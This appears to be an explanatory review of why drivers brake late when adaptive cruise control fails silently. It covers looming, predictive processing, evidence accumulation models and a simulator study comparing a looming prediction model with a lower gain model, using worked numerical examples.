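# Predictive processing and expectancy accounts of responses to unexpected automation failures

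## Silent failures, takeover requests and prediction error

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers who supervise it, or any other reliable automation, often respond late when it fails without warning. One explanation comes from predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science that says the brain constantly predicts sensory input and people act on the mismatch between prediction and input. A driver who expects the car to brake may therefore not notice at first when it doesn't.

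Suppose a driver is following a van on a motorway with ACC switched on, and the van brakes but the ACC fails to slow the car. In one version, the dashboard gives no warning, and the driver has only the view through the windscreen and the absence of deceleration to reveal the failure. In the other, an alarm sounds as the van starts to brake, and a message asks the driver to take over. The gap, the speeds and the van's braking are the same in both versions.

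In a silent failure, the automation stops doing its task, or does it wrongly, without alerting the supervisor, as when adaptive cruise control brakes far too weakly. A takeover request is a signal from the automation for the driver to resume control, and a transfer of control that begins with one is an alerted handover. Researchers have studied alerted handovers much more than silent failures, as Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures*. Their experiment covered only silent failures, and they left testing the same scenario with a warning to future work.

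### What the driver is supposed to be doing

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the standard scheme for describing the driver's role. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Silent failures cause the most difficulty at Levels 1 to 3.

- At Level 1 the system controls either speed or steering. ACC is a Level 1 system. The driver does everything else, watches the road and steps in whenever the system falls short.
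- At Level 2 the system controls speed and steering together. The driver must still monitor the road and be ready to take control at any time, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* puts it.
- At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as certain roads or speeds. The driver may stop monitoring but has to respond to a takeover request, which the standard calls a "request to intervene".

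At Levels 1 and 2, catching a silent failure is part of the driver's job. Level 3 depends on the takeover request, and if none comes, there may be nobody watching.

These levels describe expected roles, which people do not always fill. For example, SAE International still assigns the role of driver to someone who stops watching the road while using ACC. The scheme also leaves out collision warnings because, unlike takeover requests, they do not change who is driving.

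### Looming and inverse tau

Without an alarm, the driver's main evidence is visual. As the gap closes, the image of the van grows on the retina. Researchers call this growth looming and often measure it with inverse tau, the rate at which the image grows divided by its current size.

The measure is useful because it doesn't depend on the vehicle's width. A vehicle of width w at distance d fills a visual angle of roughly w/d. If the distance shrinks at a speed v, that angle grows at roughly wv/d². Dividing the growth rate by the angle leaves v/d, which is one over the time to collision at the current closing speed. The growing image therefore carries information about the time left even if the driver doesn't know the vehicle's width or distance.

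If the van is 2 metres wide and 40 metres ahead, and the car is closing on it at 8 metres per second, dividing the gap by the closing speed gives 5 seconds to collision, so inverse tau is 1/5, or 0.2 per second. The van's image gives the same value, since it spans 0.05 radians (a little under three degrees) and grows by 0.01 radians per second, a fifth of its size. At 20 metres and the same closing speed, 2.5 seconds remain and inverse tau has doubled to 0.4. That doubling took 2.5 seconds, while the previous one, from 0.1 to 0.2, took 5 seconds, so looming is faint for most of an approach and then rises very quickly.

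### Why a fixed reaction time describes braking poorly

Researchers traditionally describe emergency braking by the time from when the hazard appears, usually when the brake lights ahead come on, to when the driver brakes. In a much-cited 2000 review, Green gave typical values of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully anticipates, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise. Summala objected in the same year that drivers can respond to a complete surprise within a second if the situation is urgent enough.

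Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes in real traffic, involving cars, heavy trucks and buses. Annotators measured the width of the lead vehicle in the video, which gave an estimate of inverse tau throughout each event, and marked where the driver was looking. The researchers then fitted a simple curve to the deceleration of the driver's vehicle to find when braking began.

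The timing of drivers' braking tracked looming. In 142 of the analysable events, inverse tau was already at least 0.2 per second when the driver looked back at the road. Braking began 0.42 seconds later on average, and within one second in all but one case. In another 122 events, the driver was already looking at the road before inverse tau reached 0.2 per second. Of these drivers, 80 braked within a second after it reached that level, 20 braked before it did, and 22 took longer than a second.

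Brake lights explained little of this. In 59% of the events, the lights ahead were on the whole time, so drivers had no onset to react to. In the 34% where the lights came on in view, the driver more often than not braked more than a second later, and sometimes five or six seconds later. Braking that late seems unlikely to be a reaction to the lights.

On this reading, Green's 1.5 seconds mostly measures how long a typical test scenario takes to become urgent. Averages that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues collected from simulator studies fit the idea. All the studies used a lead vehicle that cut in and later braked without warning. Where it was 1.3 seconds ahead at that moment, drivers took 1.04 seconds on average to brake; where it was 5 seconds ahead, they took 3.32. (The studies differed in other ways too. The first used a car and the second a truck.)

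The road data contain only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked in good time. That alone could explain why so few responses came before looming reached 0.2, and Markkula and colleagues accept that it may have biased their distributions somewhat. But selection does not readily explain why so many responses cluster just after that level. The timing pattern from the road data also accounted for 73% of the variation in average response times across four simulator studies, which had not selected for near-crashes. The simulator result is the stronger argument, though it rests on a small set of averages. The dependence on urgency looks well supported, but the figure of 0.2 is a rough landmark for these particular emergencies, and there is no good reason to treat it as a constant of human vision.

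In studies of ACC failures, a comparison between drivers with and without automation means little unless the gap, the speeds and the lead vehicle's braking match. Otherwise, one group may respond later simply because its emergency developed more slowly.

### Expectancy, prediction error and surprise

Even in matched situations, some drivers brake later than others. One likely reason is expectancy, which is how likely a person thinks an event is at a given place and time. A driver expects the car ahead to brake in a queue approaching traffic lights, but not on an empty motorway. In videos of drivers who braked very late with their eyes on the road, Markkula and colleagues often saw traffic behaving unexpectedly, such as a vehicle standing still on a slip road while the driver behind was trying to merge. They offer this only as an anecdote.

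Predictive processing quantifies expectancy through prediction error, the difference between expected and actual sensory input. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017), in *Great expectations*, illustrate it with a near-crash in which a driver came up behind a truck that was about to leave the road. The truck loomed strongly, but the driver did not slow down, presumably expecting it to be gone by the time the car got there. Then another vehicle blocked the truck's way and it stopped. Until then, the looming had matched the driver's prediction, so there had been no prediction error. A theory in which unexpected looming triggers braking can explain why the driver did not slow down, which is hard to explain if looming itself is the trigger.

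ACC puts its user in a similar position every time the vehicle ahead slows down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working ACC would let inverse tau rise to 0.1 per second before its braking took effect. The ACC has now failed, and inverse tau has reached 0.2. Someone driving without ACC who expected no looming has a prediction error of 0.2. The ACC user sees the same view but has an error of 0.1, because their learned model of the car (the theory calls it the generative model) includes the ACC's braking.

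Surprise is a related quantity with a technical meaning: how improbable an observation was under the observer's expectations. If those expectations gave it a probability p, then

surprise = −log p

An observation that was certain carries zero surprise. Surprise is measured in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. If a driver in heavy traffic gives the car ahead a 1 in 4 chance of braking in the next few seconds, its braking carries 2 bits of surprise. If a driver on an otherwise empty road puts the chance at 1 in 1,024, it carries 10 bits. Surprise and prediction error usually rise together, although the same error is more surprising if the prediction was confident.

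A driver may respond late to a failure of trusted ACC, even though the failure is highly improbable, because its first moments look much like normal operation. A little looming after the van brakes is not surprising, since it also happens when the system works. The driver is surprised only once what they see differs from normal operation.

### Evidence accumulation

A model of braking also needs a step from seeing to acting. In evidence accumulation models, noisy evidence adds up over time, and the person acts when the total reaches a threshold. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models with one threshold and models with two. Two-threshold models predict which of two responses a person makes and when. One-threshold models, which include braking models of the kind discussed here, predict only the timing of a single action.

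Markkula and colleagues divide the approach to a braking vehicle into three stages. At first, looming is too weak to add to the accumulated evidence for braking, so even a driver who is watching the road does not respond to it. In the second stage, the evidence builds slowly. Looming is still small relative to random fluctuations in neural activity, so some drivers brake early in this stage and others much later. In the last stage, looming is strong, the evidence builds quickly, and everyone who is looking brakes with little delay. This would explain why response times vary widely among drivers who were watching all along, and why those who looked up late respond very quickly. Brake lights or a junction ahead also add evidence for braking, while a turn signal on the vehicle in front can count against it.

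Such models have moderate support. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications that apply them to traffic. Several comparisons suggest that accumulation models describe response timing better than a fixed delay or a threshold on the momentary signal. However, they do not consistently outperform other kinds of models, and most of the models were tested only on the data they were fitted to. The review also excludes studies focused on takeovers from automation, so its evidence comes from people who were in control themselves.

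### Three explanations for a late response

These ideas suggest at least three reasons a driver might brake late after a silent failure. The driver may not have been looking. The driver may have been looking but not very alert after supervising for a long time, so evidence accumulated slowly. Or the driver may have been alert and watching but expected the automation to handle the situation, so there was little prediction error to accumulate at first.

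Researchers can test the first explanation with records of eye movements. It applies to some ordinary crashes. In 11 of the events that Markkula and colleagues collected, the driver's eyes were still off the road at impact or at the most critical moment. Of the drivers who looked back in time, 96% braked.

Low alertness and a mistaken expectation are much harder to tell apart, because either can delay a driver's response even when their eyes are on the road. A takeover request can draw the driver's gaze, rouse a drowsy driver and correct the belief that the car will brake, all at once, so a faster response to it fits every explanation. A better test is to see which events drivers respond to late. Low alertness should slow responses to almost any event after a dull hour on the motorway, including events unrelated to the automation. A mistaken expectation should delay only responses to events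 that the automation normally handles, and it could do so in the first few minutes of a drive, while the driver is wide awake.

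## Following a car with cruise control: the predictive processing account

Engström and colleagues present their paper as a first attempt to use predictive processing in applied human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. This section explains their ideas through an imaginary driver, Anna, who has driven for years without ACC and has just bought a car that has it.

### Two ways to cancel an error

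Anna first follows a van along an empty motorway with the ACC switched off. She predicts a steady gap, so the van's image should stay the same size. When the van slows down and its image grows, she has a prediction error. She can cancel it by updating the prediction and accepting that the gap is closing, or by braking until the image stops growing, which makes her original prediction true again. Predictive processing equates perception with updating the prediction and action with changing the input. In most real situations people do both.

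Anna's generative model has several levels, which Engström and colleagues match to an established division of the driving task. The operational level covers speed, gap and steering from moment to moment. The tactical level covers the current situation, such as whether to overtake, and the strategic level covers the destination and route. Predictions pass down the hierarchy and unresolved errors pass up. For example, if Anna expects to join a queue (tactical), she also expects the van to loom (operational).

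Engström and colleagues illustrate the upward path with a driver who goes straight ahead from a lane reserved for turning right. He has a green light and thinks he is in the correct lane, but other drivers start honking. Nothing in his steering or speed explains the honking. The error disappears only when he revises his higher-level belief about which lane he is in. Anna might respond to a silent ACC failure in a similar way, first attributing a little extra looming to the van braking harder than usual, and only later questioning whether the ACC is working.

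In predictive processing, the brain predicts how the leg would feel with the brake pedal down, and spinal reflexes move the leg until the feeling matches. On the conventional view, the brain instead sends the leg a command to press the pedal. Engström and colleagues apply the predictive account to drivers' known tendency to resist when an emergency steering system suddenly turns the wheel. They suggest that drivers would resist less if the steering built up gradually and drivers had often felt it in ordinary driving. Researchers can test this prediction, although an ordinary stretch reflex already explains the resistance itself.

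### Precision and epistemic action

Some errors deserve a stronger response than others. In fog, Anna can see the lane markings beside the car clearly but can barely make out the bend ahead, so she should steer by the markings. Precision expresses how confident she can be in each. Engström and colleagues compare it to a statistical t-test, where the same difference between two groups counts for more if the measurements vary less.

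Precision also affects whether a person acts at once or checks first. If Anna looks up and finds the car slightly off its line, she is confident about how to correct it and steers back. If she wants to overtake the van, she is less certain, because another car may be coming up behind. Looking in the mirror is an epistemic action because it reduces her uncertainty about whether pulling out is safe, without moving her past the van.

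### How ACC braking becomes part of the prediction

Now Anna switches on the ACC. The first time the van slows and her car brakes without her, the deceleration surprises her, because her generative model comes from cars that slow down only when she presses the pedal. Over the following weeks, she learns to predict both how much the van looms before the ACC brakes and the push of the deceleration that follows. Engström and colleagues call this gradual learning "model tuning".

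The driver learns from the situations she has met. ACC has a maximum braking level, and if she has only seen it handle gentle slowing, she has had no chance to learn that limit. In the version of the theory that Engström and colleagues use, the brain minimises the sum of prediction error and model complexity, so learning favours simple models. "The car brakes when the van brakes" is a very simple model, and it may predict the car's behaviour well enough for months.

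The same process occurs without automation in the example of the truck that was about to leave the road. Many earlier trucks had cleared the road in time, so the driver made the tactical prediction that this one would too. That produced an operational prediction that the looming would be strong and then vanish. Engström and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 3 of 30 heavy-vehicle crashes, in which drivers joining a motorway kept up their speed behind a stopped vehicle, apparently expecting to merge before they reached it.

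The drivers in such cases may have reacted promptly to the prediction error if it began only when the truck stopped or the gap in traffic failed to appear, although an investigator could easily record their responses as slow reactions or distraction. However, nobody measured what these drivers expected. The researchers inferred it from the drivers' actions, which the expectation is also supposed to explain. They accept that only a larger set of crashes could show how common the pattern is.

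### Four kinds of mismatch

Expectations can fail because the prediction is wrong or because the confidence in it is wrong. Engström and colleagues distinguish four cases.

The first is an inaccurate model combined with a probable event. In the 1990s two-way cycle lanes became more common in Sweden and Finland. Drivers turning right had learned to look left for traffic, and roadside observations suggested that they did not look right often enough to see cyclists coming from that side. Those cyclists were no longer rare, but drivers still expected them to be. Anna would be in this position if she believed her ACC could brake as hard as she can and used it in traffic where people often brake hard.

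A driver whose model is accurate can still meet an improbable event. For example, a driver with right of way at a junction has good reason to expect that nobody will pull out. Recordings of real crashes suggest that such drivers often neither slowed down nor scanned the junction. For Anna, the equivalent is a sensor fault in an ACC that has worked for years.

False certainty means that the driver is right about what usually happens but underestimates how much it varies. A novice who texts while following another car may be right that the car ahead usually keeps going, yet badly underestimate how often it brakes. Engström and colleagues also give an example with automation, in which a driver who has rarely used a steering system in snow trusts it there as much as anywhere else, even though it is unreliable on snow.

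In false uncertainty, the situation is more predictable than the driver thinks. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, crashes dropped significantly, although many people had expected more of them. The number took two years to return to its earlier level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers distrusted their own predictions and took more care until the new rules became familiar. That is plausible, but a nationwide change that everyone knew about could have made people careful for other reasons. Anna's first week with ACC, when she keeps her foot over the brake, would also be an example of false uncertainty.

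When Anna predicts with great confidence that the ACC will brake and it does not, she cannot tell whether she was falsely certain or just unlucky. That depends on how often the ACC actually fails, so a single crash is not enough to determine whether she trusted it too much.

### Trust, monitoring and being in the loop

Engström and colleagues suggest viewing trust in automation as the precision of the driver's predictions about it. Anna's prediction that the ACC will brake would then become more precise with each uneventful drive, and her trust would increase. The researchers acknowledge that trust also involves feelings and social influences, which they largely leave aside.

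Watching the ACC is then an epistemic action, and it becomes less worthwhile as trust grows. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the ACC will fail to brake when the van next slows down. If she watches, she will find out whether it brakes, and the average surprise of the outcome is 0.47 bits. Once she puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000, the average falls to 0.011 bits, about a fortieth as much. She then has little to learn by watching, so she may turn to her phone.

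This calculation ignores the consequences of being wrong. A driver might sensibly watch for a 1 in 1,000 event if it could kill her. Engström and colleagues equate the value of information with how much it reduces surprise over time, whereas SEEV, an older model of visual scanning, treats value as a separate factor. Their account is simpler, but predicting how often Anna will look up still requires working out how her aversion to crashing enters the calculation.

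The same ideas lead to a definition of being "in the loop", a phrase that automation researchers often use but seldom define precisely. Engström and colleagues consider a driver in the loop for a task while she is generating predictions about it and cancelling the errors. With ACC on, Anna can do this without touching the controls, by predicting how the van's image will change and checking that it does, as an attentive passenger might. She is then in the loop at the operational level, although only by updating her beliefs and not by acting.

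If the driver monitors the traffic only in a general way, she is out of the operational loop but still in the tactical one. If she reads a newspaper, she is still in the strategic loop but out of the other two. Engström and colleagues suggest that having to rebuild the lower-level predictions may explain why drivers take several seconds to resume control after a takeover request at Level 3.

Engstrom (2017), the paper's lead author, said in a conference talk, *What does it mean to be in the loop?*, that being in the loop is a matter of degree and that skilled, effortless processing is enough for it. He also distinguished two ways of dropping out of the loop. A driver may stop sampling information that no longer helps to reduce prediction error, which he called a selection problem. Tiredness and long hours may instead lower activity in the generative model as a whole, which he called an activation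 problem and linked to slower evidence accumulation.

These correspond to two of the explanations for a late response, that the driver isn't looking or isn't alert. A mistaken expectation can delay a driver who is fully in the loop, so telling Anna to "stay in the loop" would not prevent this delay.

### More surprised, but slower to believe it

The theory has trouble explaining how trust affects a driver's response to an ACC failure. Engström and colleagues state that errors count for more when the prediction was precise. If trusting ACC means predicting its behavior precisely, a trusting driver should react strongly when it fails. Yet they also argue that high trust makes drivers more vulnerable to rare failures. Less monitoring could explain this vulnerability in drivers who look away, but not in those who are watching the road.

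A worked example helps, again with invented numbers. Let Anna estimate how hard the ACC is braking. Her expectation is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on normal braking, and the precision of that curve, the prior precision, stands for her trust. Her senses give a noisy reading with a precision of 1. If the reading falls short of what she expected, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with an earlier belief, gives

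share of the error that shifts the belief = sensory precision / (sensory precision + prior precision)

The share is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with a prior precision of 1, and 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 with a prior precision of 9. So if the reading is 3 units below normal, Anna lowers her estimate of the braking by 1.5 units if she is sceptical, and by only 0.3 units if she is trusting.

Surprise depends on how widely she expected the readings to vary. That variance, v, is the sum of the uncertainty in her expectation and the noise in her senses:

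v = 1/prior precision + 1/sensory precision

It is 2 for the sceptical Anna and 1.11 for the trusting one. The surprise of a reading that misses her expectation by e units is then

surprise in bits = ½ log₂(2πv) + e² / (2v ln 2)

| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Prior precision | 1 | 9 |
| Share of the error that shifts the belief | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Change in belief after a 3-unit shortfall | 1.5 units | 0.3 units |
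| Surprise at a 3-unit shortfall | 5.1 bits | 7.2 bits |
| Surprise at a 1-unit shortfall | 2.2 bits | 2.1 bits |

(Braking force is continuous, so the formula uses probability density. The absolute number of bits depends on the units, but the differences between the columns do not.)

A large shortfall surprises the trusting Anna more than the sceptic, but she changes her mind less. A shortfall below about 1.2 units surprises her slightly less than the sceptic. More evidence would eventually persuade her. If the readings are independent and equally noisy, the sceptic's estimate moves halfway to what they indicate after one reading, while the trusting Anna's takes nine.

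The same thing happens when the driver only has to judge whether the ACC has failed. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, describe a medical test that detects 99.5% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. If the patient's risk before the test was 1 in 200, a positive result raises it to only 33%. If it was 1 in 3, the same result raises it to 98%. Suppose the disease is a failed ACC and the positive test is an alarming glimpse of the van. The glimpse carries 6.1 bits of surprise for a driver who thought failure unlikely, yet that driver remains unconvinced. A driver who half expected failure is almost sure of it after only 1.6 bits.

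So, mathematically, high trust can increase surprise and delay belief at the same time. The account doesn't specify which of the two makes a driver brake. If Anna brakes when her surprise is high enough, trust should speed up her response to a clear failure, but if she brakes when she believes that the ACC isn't slowing the car, trust should delay it. It is also unclear whether trust, when described as "precision", means the precision of the earlier belief or that of the evidence. This matters because the influence of an error depends on the ratio between the two, as Litwin and Miłkowski (2020) explain in *Unification by Fiat*.

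### Can the theory be wrong?

If researchers can choose the precision to suit a result after seeing it, the theory can explain early and late braking equally well. Bowers and Davis make this complaint about Bayesian theories of the mind in general. One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem slower at low contrast, which may be one reason drivers speed up in fog. A 2002 model by Weiss and colleagues explained the illusion by assuming, without direct evidence, that people expect things to move slowly and rely more on that expectation when they can't see well. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast, and defenders of the approach replied that a different prior expectation could fit that too.

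Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, objected that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the purpose of Bayesian models and had not tested the approach against specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis replied that modellers do in practice treat a good fit as evidence that people are close to optimal. The driving account does not depend on who is right, since prediction error could make Anna brake even if she is not optimal, but it must still rule out some possible results.

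Litwin and Miłkowski criticize predictive processing directly, and use the driving paper by Engström and colleagues as one of their examples. They object to equating precision, a statistical quantity, with a feeling of trust without specifying how one gives rise to the other. They also warn that researchers can adjust precision until it fits any result, making it what earlier work called a "magic modulator". They class the driving paper among those that redescribe known phenomena in new terms and leave the testing for later.

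Much of this is fair. Engström and colleagues say that older theories of driving already contain many of their general ideas, including expectancy and mental models. The truck example fits predictive processing, but it fits equally well with the ordinary observation that people don't brake for a vehicle they expect to be gone. Litwin and Miłkowski argue that data support a theory only if they fit it better than a rival. By that standard, the truck example is evidence against theories in which looming alone triggers braking, but it does little to favour predictive processing over other theories of expectancy. However, Engström and colleagues described their examples as a first illustration and said that quantitative models were under way. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues later compared such models on ACC failures.

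Some defenders treat the theory only as a set of tools for building particular models. Litwin and Miłkowski have some sympathy for that position but still expect each model to be coherent and testable. In *Testable or bust* (Miłkowski and Litwin, 2022), they describe predictive processing as a computational framework that can fit even impossible phenomena if its users adjust it freely. They propose committing to details of how the levels of the hierarchy exchange predictions and errors, because those details limit what the theory can explain. Andy Clark, one of the theory's best-known advocates, concedes in The Brains Blog's *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* that it has plenty of holes and that much of it may turn out to be false.

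*Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* (Bowman, Collins and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful reply, a way to test explanations that appeal to precision. It considers brain responses that are larger for expected stimuli than for unexpected ones. Basic predictive coding, the version of the theory that deals with neural signals, implies the opposite, since an expected stimulus should produce little error. A defender can say that the expected stimulus had higher precision, which amplified what error there was. But Bowman and colleagues show that raising precision also makes the response start sooner and increases its frequency. If the larger response does not have those properties, the defender's explanation fails.

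Their argument is about brain signals, so it does not apply directly to braking. It does suggest a test for ACC, provided that researchers commit to a version of the theory beforehand. Researchers would expose drivers who trust the system to different degrees to the same large braking failure, while ensuring that all of them are alert and looking at the road. The most trusting drivers should brake first if trust amplifies prediction errors and drivers brake on those errors, but last if trust strengthens the prior belief that the ACC is working and drivers wait for that belief to change.

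## Cruise control that fails to brake: two models tested in a simulator

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues turned two of the explanations for a late response into models that predict braking times, and compared the predictions with how 49 drivers braked in a simulator. In the looming prediction model, the driver is alert but expects the ACC to brake. In the lower gain model, the driver has no such expectation but has become less alert while supervising the system.

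They knew of only one earlier model of braking after a silent ACC failure, Seppelt and Lee's from 2015. It assumes that drivers brake 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds (an inverse tau of 0.25 per second). The model predicts only an average braking time for each situation, although real drivers vary a good deal. It also covers only driving with ACC, so it doesn't estimate how much ACC delays braking.

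### From prediction error to braking

Both new models extend an evidence accumulation model that Svärd, Markkula and colleagues presented in *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control* (2017). Its input is the prediction error in looming:

e(t) = actual inverse tau − predicted inverse tau

The error adds up over time, and the total, A, changes at the rate

dA/dt = k · e(t) − m + noise

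The total, A, starts at zero, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. The gain, k, sets how much each error adds to the total. If the van looms less than the driver predicted, the error is negative and the total falls. The constant m stands for all the evidence for or against braking other than looming. Random noise makes braking times vary even when the emergency is the same.

Svärd and colleagues tuned their version by hand and ran it on 26 standard crash-test scenarios in which the simulated driver looks away from the road. As in recordings of real crashes, the stronger the looming when the driver looked back, the sooner the driver braked. In the less urgent near-crashes, the simulated driver took longer to brake than real drivers did. Svärd, Markkula and colleagues later tested the model more thoroughly in *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road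 glances*, where they set its parameters using real crashes and near-crashes.

The 2017 model also allows for what Svärd and colleagues call a higher-level prediction, which comes from the driver's understanding of the situation. Their example is a driver who expects a car stopped at a traffic light to pull away, and it works the same way as the example of the truck leaving the road. They did not work out how to calculate such predictions but suggested using them to model drivers whose automation fails.

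Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did this for ACC with a looming prediction model, in which the predicted inverse tau is the value a working ACC would have produced as the vehicle ahead slowed down. Only the difference between the actual and predicted values counts as evidence for braking. For simplicity, they assumed that drivers know exactly how the ACC behaves. With ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic, the predicted inverse tau is zero, so all the looming counts as evidence.

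In the lower gain model, the predicted inverse tau is zero with or without ACC, but ACC lowers k. The model draws on research on vigilance and fatigue, in which people who only monitor a system become less alert. Earlier work had shown that a change in gain accounts well for the effect of alertness on response times. A driver could be both less alert and expecting the ACC to brake, and the researchers note that future studies could combine the models.

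### A worked example

Suppose Anna is following a van at 100 km/h with a headway of 2.5 seconds, or 69.4 metres. The van brakes at 3.5 m/s², but her car carries on at 100 km/h. If she does nothing, her car will hit the van after 6.3 seconds.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues simulated this scenario on a computer. The figures below are not theirs. They come from a simplified calculation that sets m and the noise to zero. It uses the fact that inverse tau, the closing speed divided by the gap, is also the rate at which the natural logarithm of the gap falls. Adding up the actual inverse tau from the moment the van brakes gives ln(starting gap / actual gap). Adding up the predicted inverse tau gives ln(starting gap / expected gap). The difference between them, multiplied by the gain, is the evidence for braking:

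A = k · ln(expected gap / actual gap)

Anna brakes when A reaches 1, which happens when the actual gap has shrunk to e^(−1/k) of the expected gap. This is 81% at k = 4.8, the value that best fitted the drivers with ordinary cruise control.

With ordinary cruise control, Anna predicts a constant gap of 69.4 metres. After 2.7 seconds, the gap has fallen to 56.4 metres, or 81% of the prediction.

With ACC, she expects the gap to shrink somewhat anyway. An ideal ACC that kept the headway at exactly 2.5 seconds would close up on the van as both vehicles slowed, because 2.5 seconds is a shorter distance at a lower speed. After t seconds, the gap in metres would be

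expected gap = 69.44 − 8.75t + 21.875(1 − e^(−t/2.5))

The actual gap falls to 81% of this after 3.9 seconds, when it is 42.6 metres and Anna expected 52.5.

In the lower gain model, she again predicts a constant gap, but k is only 1.6. She brakes after 4.3 seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 37.2 metres, or 54% of its original length.

| Time since the van braked | Actual gap if Anna has not braked | Gap with a working ACC | A, ordinary cruise control | A, looming prediction model | A, lower gain model |
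|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 67.7 m | 67.9 m | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 s | 62.4 m | 64.0 m | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 s | 53.7 m | 58.5 m | already braking | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 s | 41.4 m | 51.9 m | already braking | already braking | 0.83 |
| **Braking begins** | | | **2.7 s** | **3.9 s** | **4.3 s** |

After one second, Anna is only 20 centimetres closer to the van than she would have been if the ACC had worked. After three seconds, both ACC models have accumulated the same evidence, although only one of the two drivers is wide awake.

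The delay means Anna has to brake harder. To stop just short of the van, she would need a steady deceleration of about 3.7 m/s² if she started braking at 2.7 seconds, 5.4 m/s² at 3.9 seconds and 6.4 m/s² at 4.3 seconds. In their simulations, Svärd and colleagues classed an event as a near-crash if the driver had to brake harder than about 4.9 m/s². By that standard, the ACC failure leads to a near-crash under either model, whereas braking at 2.7 seconds would have avoided one.

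Putting the fitted value of m back into the calculation delays braking by less than 0.2 seconds in each case. Like the original models, the calculation also makes a larger simplification by counting looming from the first instant, even when it is too faint to see. This can matter at long gaps, where the simulated driver in one of the later models, from *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), braked sooner than real drivers once the researchers removed the threshold for perceiving looming.

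Svärd and colleagues suggest treating a warning as a sudden jump in A. If an alarm added 0.5 (an invented figure) to A as the van began to brake, the driver in the looming prediction model would brake after 3.2 seconds instead of 3.9.

### The experiment

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues ran the experiment in October 2017 in Gothenburg, using a moving simulator fitted with the cabin of a Volvo XC60. They recruited 54 people, none of whom used ACC in their regular car, although 22 had tried it. They excluded five: one for simulator sickness, three for technical faults and one for misunderstanding how ordinary cruise control works. The remaining 49 had held a driving licence for 23 years on average.

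Each participant drove for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control and then, after a short break, for about 25 minutes with ACC. They followed a white van along a Swedish "2+1" road, where each direction alternates between one lane and two. The van braked six times in each drive, roughly every two and a half minutes. It always braked on a one-lane stretch with a barrier on the left, which encouraged drivers to brake rather than swerve.

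The ACC handled four of its six events. It did nothing at the third and sixth, and the car continued at 100 km/h until the driver intervened. The participants knew the study was about driver assistance systems, but nobody had told them the ACC would fail.

When the ACC worked, the van slowed at 2.5 or 4.5 m/s². When it failed, the van slowed at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 m/s², depending on which of three groups the driver was in. Every driver had therefore already seen the ACC handle harder braking than the braking at which it failed, and had good reason to expect it to cope.

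In the drive with ordinary cruise control, the van braked equally hard at the third and sixth events, so each driver's response to an ACC failure can be compared with the same driver's response without ACC. Ordinary cruise control is a better comparison than fully manual driving would have been, because in both drives the system held the speed and the driver didn't need to touch the pedals between events, but only ACC gave the driver a reason to expect automatic braking.

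### How the drivers braked

Drivers braked later when the ACC failed than at the matching events with ordinary cruise control (F(1, 46) = 329.53, p < .01). The effect was very large, with the type of cruise control accounting for 88% of the variation in braking times not explained by the other effects.

They also braked sooner when the van slowed harder (F = 9.58, p < .01). (The paper gives 1 and 46 degrees of freedom for this F value, but the reported effect size of 0.29 fits only 2 and 46, as expected with three groups.) According to Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, this was the first demonstration that urgency speeds up responses to silent failures, as it does in ordinary emergencies. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, from a separate American project that also tested silent failures in a simulator, found that models based on looming described drivers'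 responses better than traditional reaction-time models. This supports the looming signal that both models in this section use, but doesn't favor either one.

The models differ in how urgency and ACC combine. In the lower gain model, the extra delay that ACC causes shrinks clearly as the van brakes harder, while in the looming prediction model it hardly changes. The experiment showed no significant interaction between urgency and ACC (F(2, 46) = 1.81, p = .17). Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues treat this as tentative support for the looming prediction model, but note that the drivers' averages leaned in the direction the lower gain model predicts.

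This support is very weak. In the simplified calculation, raising the van's deceleration from 3.0 to 4.0 m/s² cuts the extra delay from 1.69 to 1.46 seconds in the lower gain model, and from 1.22 to 1.15 seconds in the looming prediction model. To distinguish the models, the experiment would have had to detect a difference of about 0.15 seconds between these reductions, with only 49 drivers split into three groups. A range of 1.5 to 6 m/s² would be far more informative, because the extra delay would fall by 1.2 seconds in the lower gain model and by only 0.3 seconds in the looming prediction model. But drivers would first have to learn that the ACC could cope with a van braking at 6 m/s², or they would have no reason to expect it to.

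Drivers braked sooner at the second ACC failure than at the first, but their braking did not differ significantly between the two matching events with ordinary cruise control (for the interaction, F(1, 46) = 5.81, p = .02). The researchers conclude that after one failure, drivers expected that the ACC might not work. In the looming prediction model, drivers were then less confident in predicting that the ACC would brake, so more of the looming counted as prediction error.

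Growing tiredness would have slowed the second response, since the second failure came later in the drive. But the first failure may also have made the drivers more alert, which would raise the gain. The faster second response therefore fits the idea that people learn from a failure, but it doesn't show whether the learning changes their prediction, their alertness or both.

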